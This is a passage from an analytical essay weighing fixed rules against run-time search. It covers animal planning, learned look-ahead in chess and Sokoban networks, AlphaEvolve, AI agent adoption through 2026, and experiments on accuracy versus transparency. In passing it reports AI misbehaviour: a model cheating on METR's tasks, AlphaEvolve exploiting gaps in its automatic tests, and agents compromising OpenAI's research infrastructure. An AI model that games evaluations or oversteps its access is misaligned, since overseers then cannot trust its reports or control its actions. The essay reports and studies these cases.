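Most organisms do little or no planning. Bacteria and plants have no brain, and much animal behavior is reflex or habit. Mugan and MacIver (2020) point out in *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators* that lampreys and mammals share the basic brain structure that supports habits, so that structure probably appeared very early in vertebrate evolution. Planning a route also requires the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex in mammals, or their counterparts in birds.

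This may be weaker evidence for fixed rules than it seems, because Mugan and MacIver's simulations suggest that many animals would gain little from planning. In the simulations, a prey animal crosses a grid to reach safety while a predator hunts it. One kind of prey plans before each step by imagining its own possible moves and the predator's replies, searching up to 5,000 future states with the kind of tree search that AlphaZero uses. The other kind acts from habit, picking a complete path from a stored set, favoring paths that have worked before, and following it to the end.

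In open water, planning further ahead helped prey that could see a long way. But habit did about as well as the best planning at every visual range, because nearly all the successful paths looked alike. On land, habit again did about as well when there were few obstacles or a great many. Planning was clearly better only with a moderate number of obstacles, where patches of cover alternated with open ground, as in a savanna. There the prey could hide, and the best route depended on what the predator did.

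A fish's short range of vision also limits how much planning can help it. Animals can see at least a hundred times farther in air than in water, so a fish often has only about a second to respond to a predator. *A short natural history of mental time travels* links this short warning time to the extremely quick escape reflexes of fish.

The stored paths came from the planner's successes, which makes habit's good results less surprising. Like the tables of explicit MPC, these paths were answers that a search had already found. In the cluttered environments, though, the comparison put fixed rules at a disadvantage. Once the habitual prey set off, it ignored the predator, whereas even a PID controller responds to new measurements. A rule that chose each step from the predator's current position might have closed part of the gap with the planner. The planner also had a full map and an accurate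 model of the predator's behavior.

So the rarity of planning in nature fits the simplicity explanation at least as well as the view that optimizers are worse. Counting organisms has the same flaw as counting valves in the second section, because most organisms never face problems where planning helps.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Chess engines search because programmers wrote the search. A network that learned to search through training, without being programmed to, would be more informative. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for this in Leela Chess Zero's network, with the engine's external search switched off.

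Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept the roughly 22,500 that Leela's network solved and a weaker version did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. A network that looks ahead should use information about h4 when it chooses the knight move. Leela's network keeps a separate set of activations for each square, so the researchers could test this. They made a small change to the position that altered the best move, ran the network on both versions, and copied the activations for a single square from the run on the changed position into the run on the original.

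Copying the square of White's second move in one of the middle layers reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding squares where an effect would be expected anyway, copying the most important other square in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average. A simple classifier could also identify White's second move from the network's activations with 92% accuracy.

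This is good evidence that the network uses information about future moves. But Jenner and colleagues followed only the best line of play in each puzzle, and search also requires comparing alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tested for this in positions where the network rated two first moves similarly. Disrupting the network's processing of the follow-up to one move often made it favor the other, as it would if the network were comparing them. Cruz also found weak signs that the network processes moves up to seven ahead, counting both players' moves, but could not rule out sophisticated pattern matching.

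Even if the network compares moves, it doesn't always act on the result. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would play if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which it would have played the correct move after some earlier layer but not after the last one. Look-ahead was working normally in these puzzles, but later layers had shifted toward safer moves. When Sandmann and colleagues steered the network away from safer moves, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

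The network has a second output, which estimates the chance of winning. In 97% of these puzzles, this estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move the network chose. A very short program that tried both moves and compared the estimates would have chosen correctly in those puzzles. Look-ahead is only one of several influences on the move Leela's network chooses.

Leela is also a weaker test because of how it is trained. Sandmann and colleagues explain that Leela's developers train the network to predict how often a separate tree search visits each move. The network, like the chess network in the previous section, therefore learned from an optimizer's choices. This shows that training can compress some of a search into a network, but not that training would have produced search without an example to copy.

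### Routes in a box-pushing puzzle

Networks that play Sokoban had no such example. In this puzzle, the player pushes boxes through a small maze onto targets but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The networks learned by reinforcement learning, without a tree search or a model of the game. But their designers gave them a structure that repeats its computation several times before each move, which makes an iterative search possible.

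In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers to predict from the network's activations for each square whether a box would later leave that square, and in which direction. The predicted directions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Giving the network five extra steps of computation before it moved made the routes more accurate.

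To find out whether the network used these routes, they built levels where a box could reach its target by a short path or a long one. They then altered the activations to represent the short path as unused and the box's first push as going along the long path. The network solved the level by the long path 56% to 81% of the time, depending on which layer they altered. After random changes of similar size, it did so 4% to 32% of the time. The evidence that the network evaluates its routes is less systematic, consisting mostly of examples in which it drops a blocked route and finds another.

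In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that a similar network's plan predicted its actions about 50 steps ahead. The network sometimes paced in circles at the start of a level to get more computing time, and training rewarded it for doing so.

In a later paper, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out part of the network's planning algorithm from its weights. Suppose a box can reach its target by going down and then right, or right and then down. At first the network represents both routes. It extends them forward from the box and backward from the target, a few squares at a time. If a route runs into a wall, a negative signal travels back along it and erases it. If two routes leave the same square in different directions, the stronger signal suppresses the weaker one.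 When the team removed the connections that cause this suppression, both routes stayed active.

This is the best evidence so far that training can produce search over alternatives. The team found the same mechanisms in four other networks they trained separately. They conclude that agentic "mesa-optimizers" exist. Hubinger and colleagues use that word for optimizers that training produces inside a network.

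It is a little less clear whether the network has an objective. Training penalized it for every step, but the strength of a route's signal doesn't reflect the route's length. The network usually takes short routes because they connect first, and the team used this to make it take the longer of two routes. The network does favor routes that reach a target and reject those that hit walls, which is close to the definition in the first section. But its options are as limited as the heater's, since it can only move around a grid and push boxes.

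### Planning a rhyme

The evidence from language models is weaker. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. They found activity corresponding to candidate rhyming words at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. Suppressing one word there and activating another changed how the second line ended. In an example reported in TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, the first line ends with "grab it", and the model already represents "rabbit" before it starts the second line.

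The model had therefore selected a likely ending before it wrote the words leading up to it. That is planning in an ordinary sense, but it doesn't show that the model composed several possible lines and chose the best.

Other models may not do even this much. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested three families of open models at more than ten sizes. In the largest model of each family, a simple classifier could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. They then replaced those activations with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the other rhyme up to 63% of the time, though on only five pairs of prompts. The rest almost never switched and kept taking the rhyme from the last word of the first line, which a model can do without any plan.

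Gemma's result is also ambiguous, because the test measured whether the rhyme sound changed, and the model may carry forward "rhymes with night" without having chosen a word. *What's the plan?* (2026) also changed rhymes by altering activations, across many models. But Ma and Rui report that in most of the open models tested, the alteration worked when applied at the rhyming word but not at the line break.

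None of this shows that training produces search more freely than engineers do. Researchers looked for search in networks that play chess and Sokoban because those games seem to need it, and Jenner and colleagues discarded the easy puzzles. Programmers have also long written search algorithms for both games by hand. To support the prediction, researchers would have to find learned search in the kinds of products where engineers leave it out.

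### Two uses of AlphaEvolve

Programs are easier to examine than networks because people can read the code and see whether it searches. In AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, a language model rewrites programs, an automatic test scores the new versions, and the next round starts from the best ones.

In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) used AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. In many of these, the goal is to find an object that scores well by some measure, such as an efficient packing of shapes. For most of them, AlphaEvolve wrote search algorithms rather than programs that construct the object directly. Each algorithm had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far.

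The mathematicians asked for search algorithms, so search didn't appear unprompted, but they report that this gave much better results than asking for the object directly. Each call to the language model is slow and expensive, while the program it writes can test millions of candidates with little compute. In the budget model from the third section, a single call could provide about 20 bits of search, which can make search worthwhile even for a problem with only one situation.

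The researchers also ran AlphaEvolve in a second mode, in which the program had to work for every size of a problem. This mode produced direct constructions that people could study, whereas the search algorithms from the first mode were hard to interpret. For one geometric problem, AlphaEvolve found a general construction, and two other AI systems then proved its properties and checked the proof.

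By contrast, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a short rule that runs in Google's data centers and helps Borg, the system that assigns computing jobs to machines. By May 2025 the rule had been in use for more than a year, and it recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. Google DeepMind calls the rule simple and says its advantages include being easy to understand, debug, predict and deploy.

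### From networks to readable code

Google's compiler engineers have moved in a similar direction. A compiler often has to decide whether to replace a function call with a copy of the function's code, which can make the finished program smaller or larger. In 2021 Google began using a neural network for some of these decisions, including when compiling Chrome for phones. In *Magellan*, Chen, Novikov and colleagues (2025) instead used AlphaEvolve to write the rule for making them as ordinary C++ code.

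The new rule has 143 lines, compared with 2,115 for the handwritten one. Across more than ten applications, the new rule reduced program size by an average of 8.79%, and the neural network reduced it by 8.52%. Chen and colleagues say engineers can add the new rule to the compiler as if a person had written it. When the goal was speed, the evolved rules only roughly matched the handwritten ones.

Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Man-Made Heuristics Are Dead. Long Live Code Generators!*, argue for doing this throughout computer systems. They say neural networks often outperform handwritten rules, but many systems can't use them because the networks are opaque, slow to run, hard to deploy and possibly unsafe. Their system generated 500 candidate rules for deciding what a cache should delete. The best one gives an item points for each use and subtracts some for age and size. The rule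 matched or beat all 14 existing methods on the data used to develop it, and beat all of them on 48% of the recordings in the same collection.

Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026) argue in *Scheduling That Speaks* that factory operators may not follow a schedule they don't understand. Their method searches for a short list of if-else statements that choose among standard rules, such as "do the shortest job first". On large problems, the resulting schedules were close to or better than those from a conventional solver given an hour per problem. This supports the view that fixed rules can be as good as search even on large problems, though an hour may simply not have been enough for the solver.

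### The task or the evaluator?

AlphaEvolve wrote search algorithms for mathematicians, who didn't need to read the code, and a simple rule for engineers, who valued being able to read it. The tasks also differed in ways that would have favored the same designs, so these results don't establish that evaluators keep search out of products.

A mathematician needs to solve each problem only once and can easily wait 100 seconds for an answer, but a data center has to place new jobs constantly. If it placed 1,000 jobs a second and ran a 100-second search for each, it would have 100,000 searches running at any moment, which could easily use more computing power than better placement would save. A rule that gives an immediate answer is the better design here, even if nobody ever reads the rule.

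The limits that Dwivedula and colleagues set for their generated code point the same way. Code that controls network traffic inside the Linux kernel may not contain unbounded loops, and code for a cache may not examine everything in the cache. These limits exclude most kinds of run-time search, and they are there mainly because the code has to be fast. (The cache does still compare items, since it deletes the one with the lowest score, but it doesn't work through what would happen next.)

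AlphaEvolve's other products for Google also suggest that the task matters more. It found a better way to divide up a matrix multiplication used in training Gemini, Google's language model, which made that step 23% faster. It also removed unnecessary bits from a chip circuit. Neither product searches when it runs, even though readability should matter less for them than for Borg, because engineers can judge both by measuring speed and checking that the output is still correct.

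Readability probably did affect the choice in the compiler, where the evolved code and the neural network performed about equally well. But both are fixed rules, and a demand for readable designs can lead engineers to choose one fixed rule over another without affecting whether they use search.

Evaluators may have more influence where nobody can check each answer. If AlphaEvolve's search algorithm returns a packing of shapes, a mathematician can verify the packing without understanding how the algorithm found it. Such checks matter because AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited gaps in the automatic tests, which Georgiev and colleagues had to design carefully. A scheduler's latest decision is much harder to check because its quality depends on which jobs arrive later, so an engineer has more reason to want a rule she can read. A cleaner test of evaluators' influence would have AlphaEvolve write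 the same scheduler twice, with the same time limits, and let engineers reject unreadable code in only one run.

The distinction between the two kinds of product may also matter less in future. Dwivedula and colleagues want computer systems to generate a new rule whenever their workload changes, and to keep using the old one until the new one is ready. Each rule would be fixed, but an optimizer would keep replacing it. If it did so every hour, the whole system would behave much like the MPC heater, which also makes a new plan every hour.

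## AI agents from 2023 to 2026 as a current test

Refineries and package managers are imperfect tests because we already know their outcomes. Nobody knows yet how far companies will trust AI agents. If engineers restrict agents because the agents are unreliable, the restrictions should loosen as reliability improves, starting where mistakes do the least harm. The 2025 practitioner interviews, in which 16 of 20 teams had fixed the workflow in advance, provide a baseline for comparison.

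### How long a task an agent can finish

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, rates AI models by the length of the tasks they can finish, where length means the time a skilled person needs. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it fits a logistic curve to each model's results. If $t$ is the human time for a task and $h$ is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, the curve has the form

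$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. METR reads off the lengths at which the curve passes 50% and 80%. The earlier values below come from Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, and from tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. The last three rows come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

| Model | Length at 50% success | Length at 80% success |
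|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 4 minutes | – |
| o1, December 2024 | 40 minutes | – |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12 hours | 70 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version), April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours |

METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles every 3.6 months. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), put the doubling time at seven months.

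The recent values are very uncertain. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in the older test took people 16 hours or more, so the 95% interval for Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. Most of the human times in the new test are estimates. Cheating is a bigger problem. Metavert reports that in June 2026 METR could not settle on a figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on some tasks. The result was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success.

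An evaluator also cares more about the 80% column than the 50% one, and probably wants a stricter threshold than either. METR doesn't publish a 99% figure, since it would need many more tasks and would depend heavily on the choice of method, but extending the curve shows roughly what it implies. For Mythos Preview, the drop from 17.4 hours at 50% to 3.1 hours at 80% gives a $\beta$ of about 0.8, and the curve then reaches 99% at about three and a half minutes. That number could easily be wrong by a large factor, but it does show how a model can finish two-day tasks half the time and still be hard to trust with a short one.

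The failures are also unevenly spread across tasks. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. An engineer could safely hand over the first group today if she could identify those tasks in advance, but usually she can't.

### How much people hand over

The most detailed figures on agent use come from OpenAI, which published measurements of its own research staff in September and November 2026. The September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), counts eight hours of an agent's running time as one agent-workday. The November running-time figure below comes from a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

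| Period in 2026 | Task length at 50% success (METR) | Agent use among OpenAI's researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the year | 12 hours | The median researcher uses agents modestly |
| April and May | 17.4 hours | Agents' total running time is below people's working time |
| Mid-August | No usable figure for GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday; median use above $600 a day |
| October and November | About a work week | 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day; median use of $2,400 a day |

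METR's hours measure how hard a task is for a person, and agents usually finish such tasks several times faster. OpenAI's workdays instead add up the running time of agents working in parallel, so 5.7 workdays in a day could be two agents running almost around the clock or dozens of short runs. OpenAI also builds and sells these agents, so its researchers are among the least typical users. The May 2026 Faster, Please! essay *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argued that a new autonomy record would not by itself persuade American companies to hand over control.

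Use of agents rose after their capability did, as the timing prediction requires, but this is weak evidence because both rose all year. Success rates on real work are more useful. In the November update to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the estimated share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers still stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before the September report.

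These rates are far below what METR's tests would suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the author and investor Ramez Naam used the companies' own data to calculate the 80% task length for real work. He got about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, with OpenAI's figure adjusted upward to account for ambiguous or impossible tasks. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 41 and 33 times higher, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a task, while a company's own staff know their code and work faster.

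If agents on real work are 80% reliable only on tasks of up to about a quarter of an hour, companies that limit what their agents can do are responding sensibly to unreliable systems. Someone who looks only at METR's chart might conclude instead that agents became reliable in 2026 and companies restricted them anyway, which would favor the view that freer agents are a worse design.

Researchers also kept using agents after a serious failure. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service its training ran on, restored it with tighter restrictions, and paused some training for two weeks. Median daily use of agents roughly quadrupled between August and October. That fits the retention prediction, though a company whose business is agents was unlikely to give them up anyway.

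### Where mistakes are easy to catch

The longest autonomous projects have been in mathematics that a computer can check. In August 2026 dozens of agents running Anthropic's model Claude took 11 days to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step. Anthropic says the agents proved about 30,300 theorems, used 29,500 of them, and produced 13 million lines of code. Humans contributed to the mathematics only by giving occasional instructions about what to do next, such as a request to finish one of the main intermediate theorems soon.

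The first attempts failed. Agents made some early progress, then lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The project succeeded after Anthropic moved it to Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University laboratory, helped to build. Prove2Me keeps a graph of which theorem statements depend on which others. An agent can pick an unproved statement from the graph and work on it without remembering everything that came before. The underlying model was general-purpose, so better organization removed the immediate obstacle.

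A mistake in a Lean proof is almost harmless, because a wrong step doesn't compile and the agent tries again. Anthropic had to check little else, mainly that the final statement really was Fermat's Last Theorem, which a program did by comparing it with the version in Lean's standard library. When a test catches every mistake, it doesn't matter if an agent fails nine times out of ten, provided the attempts are cheap to run.

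Agents do much worse on tasks that require judgment. METR's November tests included tasks with no automatic score. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving, though. Faisal notes that METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while a year earlier every model had been clearly below it.

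So autonomy has gone furthest where errors are easy to detect. This seems to support the stakes prediction well, but capability is a confounder. Developers train models by reinforcement learning, which works best when a computer can score the answer, so automatic checking makes agents better at a task as well as easier to trust. Agents might have spread in code and mathematics simply because they are most capable there, even if nobody had worried about their mistakes.

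OpenAI's breakdown by type of work doesn't settle this. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. They did badly at this last type even though engineers can test code. The Russian report also gives a 72% success rate for answering technical questions. In September, OpenAI singled out the growth of two uses, monitoring and technical help. Researchers seem to delegate more of the work that agents do well, though OpenAI warns that staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as models improved.

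The Fermat proof is also a doubtful example of an embedded optimizer. The agents searched for 11 days, but the finished proof contains no search. By the definitions in the first section, their work was design-time optimization, like the calculation behind the collision-avoidance table. Most code that agents write also contains no search, so a company could use thousands of coding agents and still ship software made almost entirely of fixed rules. The rise of coding agents shows that people accept powerful search when they can check its output, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they want search running inside the product.

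### The case for removing the person

Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* takes its idea of a tool from Holden Karnofsky's writing on AI risk in the early 2010s. Karnofsky described a tool as a program that calculates which action would score best and displays the answer. An agent does the same calculation and then carries out the action. Both search at run time. Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a tool, does this when it compares routes. Gwern's economic argument is therefore mostly about whether a person has to approve each action, and it would still apply if every tool already contained an optimizer.

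The argument rests on Amdahl's law, under which the slowest step limits the whole process. If a person's approval takes up half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed. As AI gets faster, the person causes a larger share of the delay, and the gain from removing them grows. Gwern's example is a form of chess in which people play with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the players mainly picked among the program's suggestions, and from around 2007 human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

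Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that agents are at least as good as tools, since an agent can always choose to only give advice. This is true of the best possible agent, but a real agent has to know when not to act, and the proof assumes that it has enough data to learn this. Companies that restrict agents worry about ones that don't know when to stop. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop adoption, and expects people to prefer agents "unless they're considerably worse".

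Suppose a reviewer who costs $150 an hour needs an hour to check an agent's work and always finds any mistake. If the agent fails on 20% of tasks, skipping review saves $150 per task but lets those failures through. That is worthwhile only if a missed failure costs less than $750 on average. If the agent fails on 1% of tasks, the limit rises to $15,000. So as agents become more reliable, autonomy should spread gradually from tasks where mistakes are cheap to tasks where they are expensive, as the stakes prediction implies.

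The RAND Corporation, a research organization, has tried to estimate what is at stake for a whole economy. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, modeled two extremes from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI only makes human workers and researchers more productive. In Agent World, it can replace them and copy itself. Across many simulations with different assumptions, Agent World grew 3.8 percentage points a year faster on average, and its economy ended up between three and four times as large. (The summary and introduction give slightly different figures.)

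A few extreme runs account for much of those averages. An advantage of 3.8 points a year compounds to a factor of only about 2 over twenty years, and the median advantage of 2.6 points to a factor of about 1.7, but in some simulations Agent World ended up several orders of magnitude larger. In about 2% of simulations Tool World grew faster, because the agents were inefficient and short of computing power.

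Sytsma assumes that the agents are safe, aligned and successfully deployed, and says that this is unproven. This assumption sets the expected cost of failures in the second section's inequality to zero. The model also limits Tool World's growth by the size of the human population, so Agent World outgrows it almost by construction. We therefore can't use the model to judge whether engineers are right to restrict agents, but it does show how strongly a company or country would be tempted to loosen the restrictions if it believed the agents were safe. Sytsma estimates that Tool World's unmodeled advantages, such as safety and stability, would have to be worth 1.2 to 2.8 times current annual GDP to make up for the lost growth.

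### Prices, fashion and vendors

Companies may also adopt agents for reasons other than reliability, most obviously price. METR has compared what people and agents spend to get the same improvement in a public contest to train a small language model quickly. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports a rough estimate that people spent about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Agents were the better value only for budgets below a threshold, which ranged from $0 to $3,300 depending on the model. Cheaper agents would raise that threshold even if they were no more reliable.

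Running time is a better measure of agent use than OpenAI's spending figures, which multiply use by list prices that its own researchers don't pay. Running time rose much less than spending between August and the autumn. Use grew more in monitoring and technical help than in other work, which suggests that reliability matters as well as price. If low prices alone were driving adoption, use should grow about equally across all kinds of work, since an hour of an agent's time costs the same whatever it is doing.

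Fashion and sales pressure are harder to rule out, since most of the evidence comes from companies that sell agents. OpenAI publicly promised an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and then reported that it had built one. When it asked researchers what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. These answers suggest real enthusiasm, but the choices were hypothetical.

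Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, is a slightly better case. According to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, Cognition was founded on a bet that agents should run for hours at a time, but for its first year the models were not good enough. Cognition wanted autonomy before the models could provide it, as the inability explanation predicts. But Cognition sells agents, Anthropic sells Cognition the model, and the article is marketing for both.

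### A result that would favor inferiority

A few more years of slow adoption would prove little, because companies take a long time to change how they work and agents may stay unreliable on real tasks. Better evidence will come from jobs where agents become at least as reliable as the fixed workflows they might replace, at a similar price. Suppose that by 2029 agents finish day-long tasks in some company's own work 99% of the time, but its engineers have tried letting the agent plan and gone back to writing out the steps in advance. That would be strong evidence that run-time search is the worse design for that job.

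A study of these agents should record whether a person approves the result separately from whether the agent plans its own steps. A company might let an agent choose its own steps and still have a person sign off on the result, for legal reasons or because customers expect it. That would show a demand for oversight, not that optimizers are worse. A company that drops the sign-off but keeps the steps fixed would be much stronger evidence that they are worse.

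Agents could also write the programs that replace them. Suppose a firm has an agent process its invoices, and after a month asks it to write an ordinary program to do the job. The program is faster, costs almost nothing to run and behaves the same way every time, so the firm uses the agent again only when the invoice format changes. If this became the usual pattern as agents improved, it would suggest that firms prefer fixed rules even when they have an excellent optimizer available. Counts of firms that use agents would not show this shift, because the firm would still count as a user.

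## Experiments on whether people trade accuracy for transparency

A firm may replace an agent with an ordinary program because the program is cheaper or because people can read it. If the desire for readable programs is strong, evaluators could keep rejecting opaque designs even after engineers learn to make them reliable. Psychologists and market researchers have tried to measure how much people value transparency by asking them to give up accuracy or money for it.

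Participants in these experiments aren't told whether a system searches when it runs, so the results are evidence about opacity. They apply to optimizers only where optimizers are harder to understand than the alternative.

### Accuracy against explanation

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the US and UK. In one of them, 170 Americans read about uses of AI and rated from 1 to 5 how important it was that each AI's decisions be explainable in non-technical terms, even if the AI performed accurately. The median rating was 4 overall, 5 for reviewing parole and 2 for organizing pictures. Ratings did not differ significantly between AIs that made the decision and AIs that only advised a person. In samples that matched the US and UK populations, ratings were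 about 1.5 points higher for high-stakes uses than for low-stakes ones.

The team also varied the stakes and the scarcity of the resource within the same scenario. In one, an AI decided who got a flu vaccine when the flu was mild or deadly and the vaccine was plentiful or scarce. Other scenarios covered hurricane rescues, insurance claims, hiring and standby seats on flights. People cared more about explanations when the stakes were high or the resource was scarce.

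People in those studies did not have to give up any accuracy to get an explanation. In two others, they had to set a slider between an AI that was completely accurate but not at all explainable and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. On average they leaned toward accuracy, and they leaned further when stakes were high or resources scarce, the same conditions that had made people want explanations more. The two findings are compatible, because a deadlier flu makes both an explanation and a correct decision more valuable, and the slider measures only which of the two gained more value.

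The preference for accuracy was fairly weak. The reported statistics imply that the standard deviation of the answers was about four times the average lean toward accuracy, so a large minority probably preferred explainability. In the larger slider study, where each of 1,344 people saw only one level of stakes, the effect of stakes was tiny (0.06 standard deviations). The slider may also have favored accuracy, since an AI that is always right is useful even if nobody understands it, while a fully explainable AI that is never right is useless.

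*Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts* (Hunsicker, König and Langer, 2025) asked 468 people to imagine choosing a system for an organization. System A was 75% accurate and fully transparent, B was 85% accurate and partly transparent, and C was 95% accurate and completely opaque. With these figures, people's choices can show how much accuracy they would give up, which a slider without numbers can't. Depending on the group, the system would predict an eye disease, screen job applicants, score borrowers or pick offenders for a rehabilitation program.

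The mean and spread of the choices imply that about a third of the participants picked each system, so about a third accepted 25 errors in every 100 cases instead of 5 to get a system they could understand. The fitted model implies that just over 40% chose the opaque system in medicine and just under 30% did in hiring. But what the system was used for, the wording and a request to justify the choice together explained only about 4% of the variation. People who generally trust automated systems tended to choose accuracy, while people who enjoy exploring technology tended to choose transparency.

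The request to justify the choice is relevant because real evaluators often have to do this. Hunsicker and colleagues had expected it to make people favor transparency. Instead, it seemed to make them favor accuracy slightly, but the effect was not robust when people who had missed the instruction were excluded.

Their participants spent about seven minutes on the whole questionnaire. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* describes two 18-person citizens' juries in Britain that each spent five days comparing AI systems. The jurors also favored accuracy in healthcare, but in other areas they valued explainability as much as accuracy, or more. So quick answers probably don't fully explain the difference between medicine and other uses. Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that patients may not expect to follow a doctor's reasoning either, so they lose less when an AI's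 diagnosis is opaque.

### Paying for an explanation

Market researchers usually measure the value of a feature with conjoint analysis. They show people several complete products, ask which they would choose, and infer from many choices how much each feature matters. If an explanation raises a product's score by 0.4 and each extra euro lowers it by 0.1, the explanation is worth €4.

*Consumers are willing to pay a price for explainable, but not for green AI* (2022) used this method to have more than 1,000 people in Germany choose among personal AI assistants. They valued explanations, but minor costs cancelled out the added value. Osaka University's *AI assistants offer challenging choice* (2024) reports that Japanese consumers valued transparency more than performance. Asia Research News gives the sample as 833 adults. These results don't necessarily conflict, because someone can care more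 about transparency than performance and still not want to pay much for it.

People who buy software for a company may think differently. Berger and von Garrel (2023), in *How to design a value-based Chatbot for the manufacturing industry*, recruited 162 decision-makers at German manufacturers, about three-quarters of whom helped to buy their company's software. Each of them saw ten sets of three imaginary chatbots, which could do jobs like checking inventories or arranging meetings. The chatbots' prices included these amounts per 1,000 requests:

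| Feature | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | No explanation, €25 | Basic statistical explanation, €50 | Explanation of how it reached its conclusion, €100 |
| Reliability | 89–90%, €25 | 94–95%, €25 | 99%, €75 |

The buyers valued 99% reliability most, but they also valued transparency highly. They valued the fullest explanation at €75 more than no explanation, which is about a fifth of the €370 that the researchers took as the average market price.

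The €75 comes from prices that Berger and von Garrel set themselves, partly from what comparable products cost in March 2022, before ChatGPT was released, so it doesn't measure what buyers were willing to pay. Each chatbot's price was also the sum of a base price and the prices of its features, which makes it hard to separate how much buyers liked a feature from how much they disliked paying for it. Nobody had to give up reliability for transparency, because one of the offers combined 99% reliability with the fullest explanation for €425. The experiment suggests that professional buyers want both when they can have both, but it doesn't show which they would give up if they had to choose.

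### Does transparency help people catch mistakes?

One reason to give up accuracy for transparency is to notice when a system is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some people saw a model with two features, bathrooms and floor area, and others saw one with eight. Half of each group could see the model's formula, and the other half could not. The apartments and the model's predictions were the same for everyone, so any difference in behavior came from how the model was presented.

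People who saw the simple formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature black box did. On ordinary apartments, most people would have done better by accepting the prediction.

More surprisingly, people who could see the model's formula corrected one of its mistakes less than people who couldn't. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its prediction for an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms was much too high. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd floor plan. In their third experiment, where people made their own estimates before they saw the model, transparency no longer made a clear difference. In the fourth, it did harm again, but the harm essentially disappeared when a message warned people that the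 apartment was unusual.

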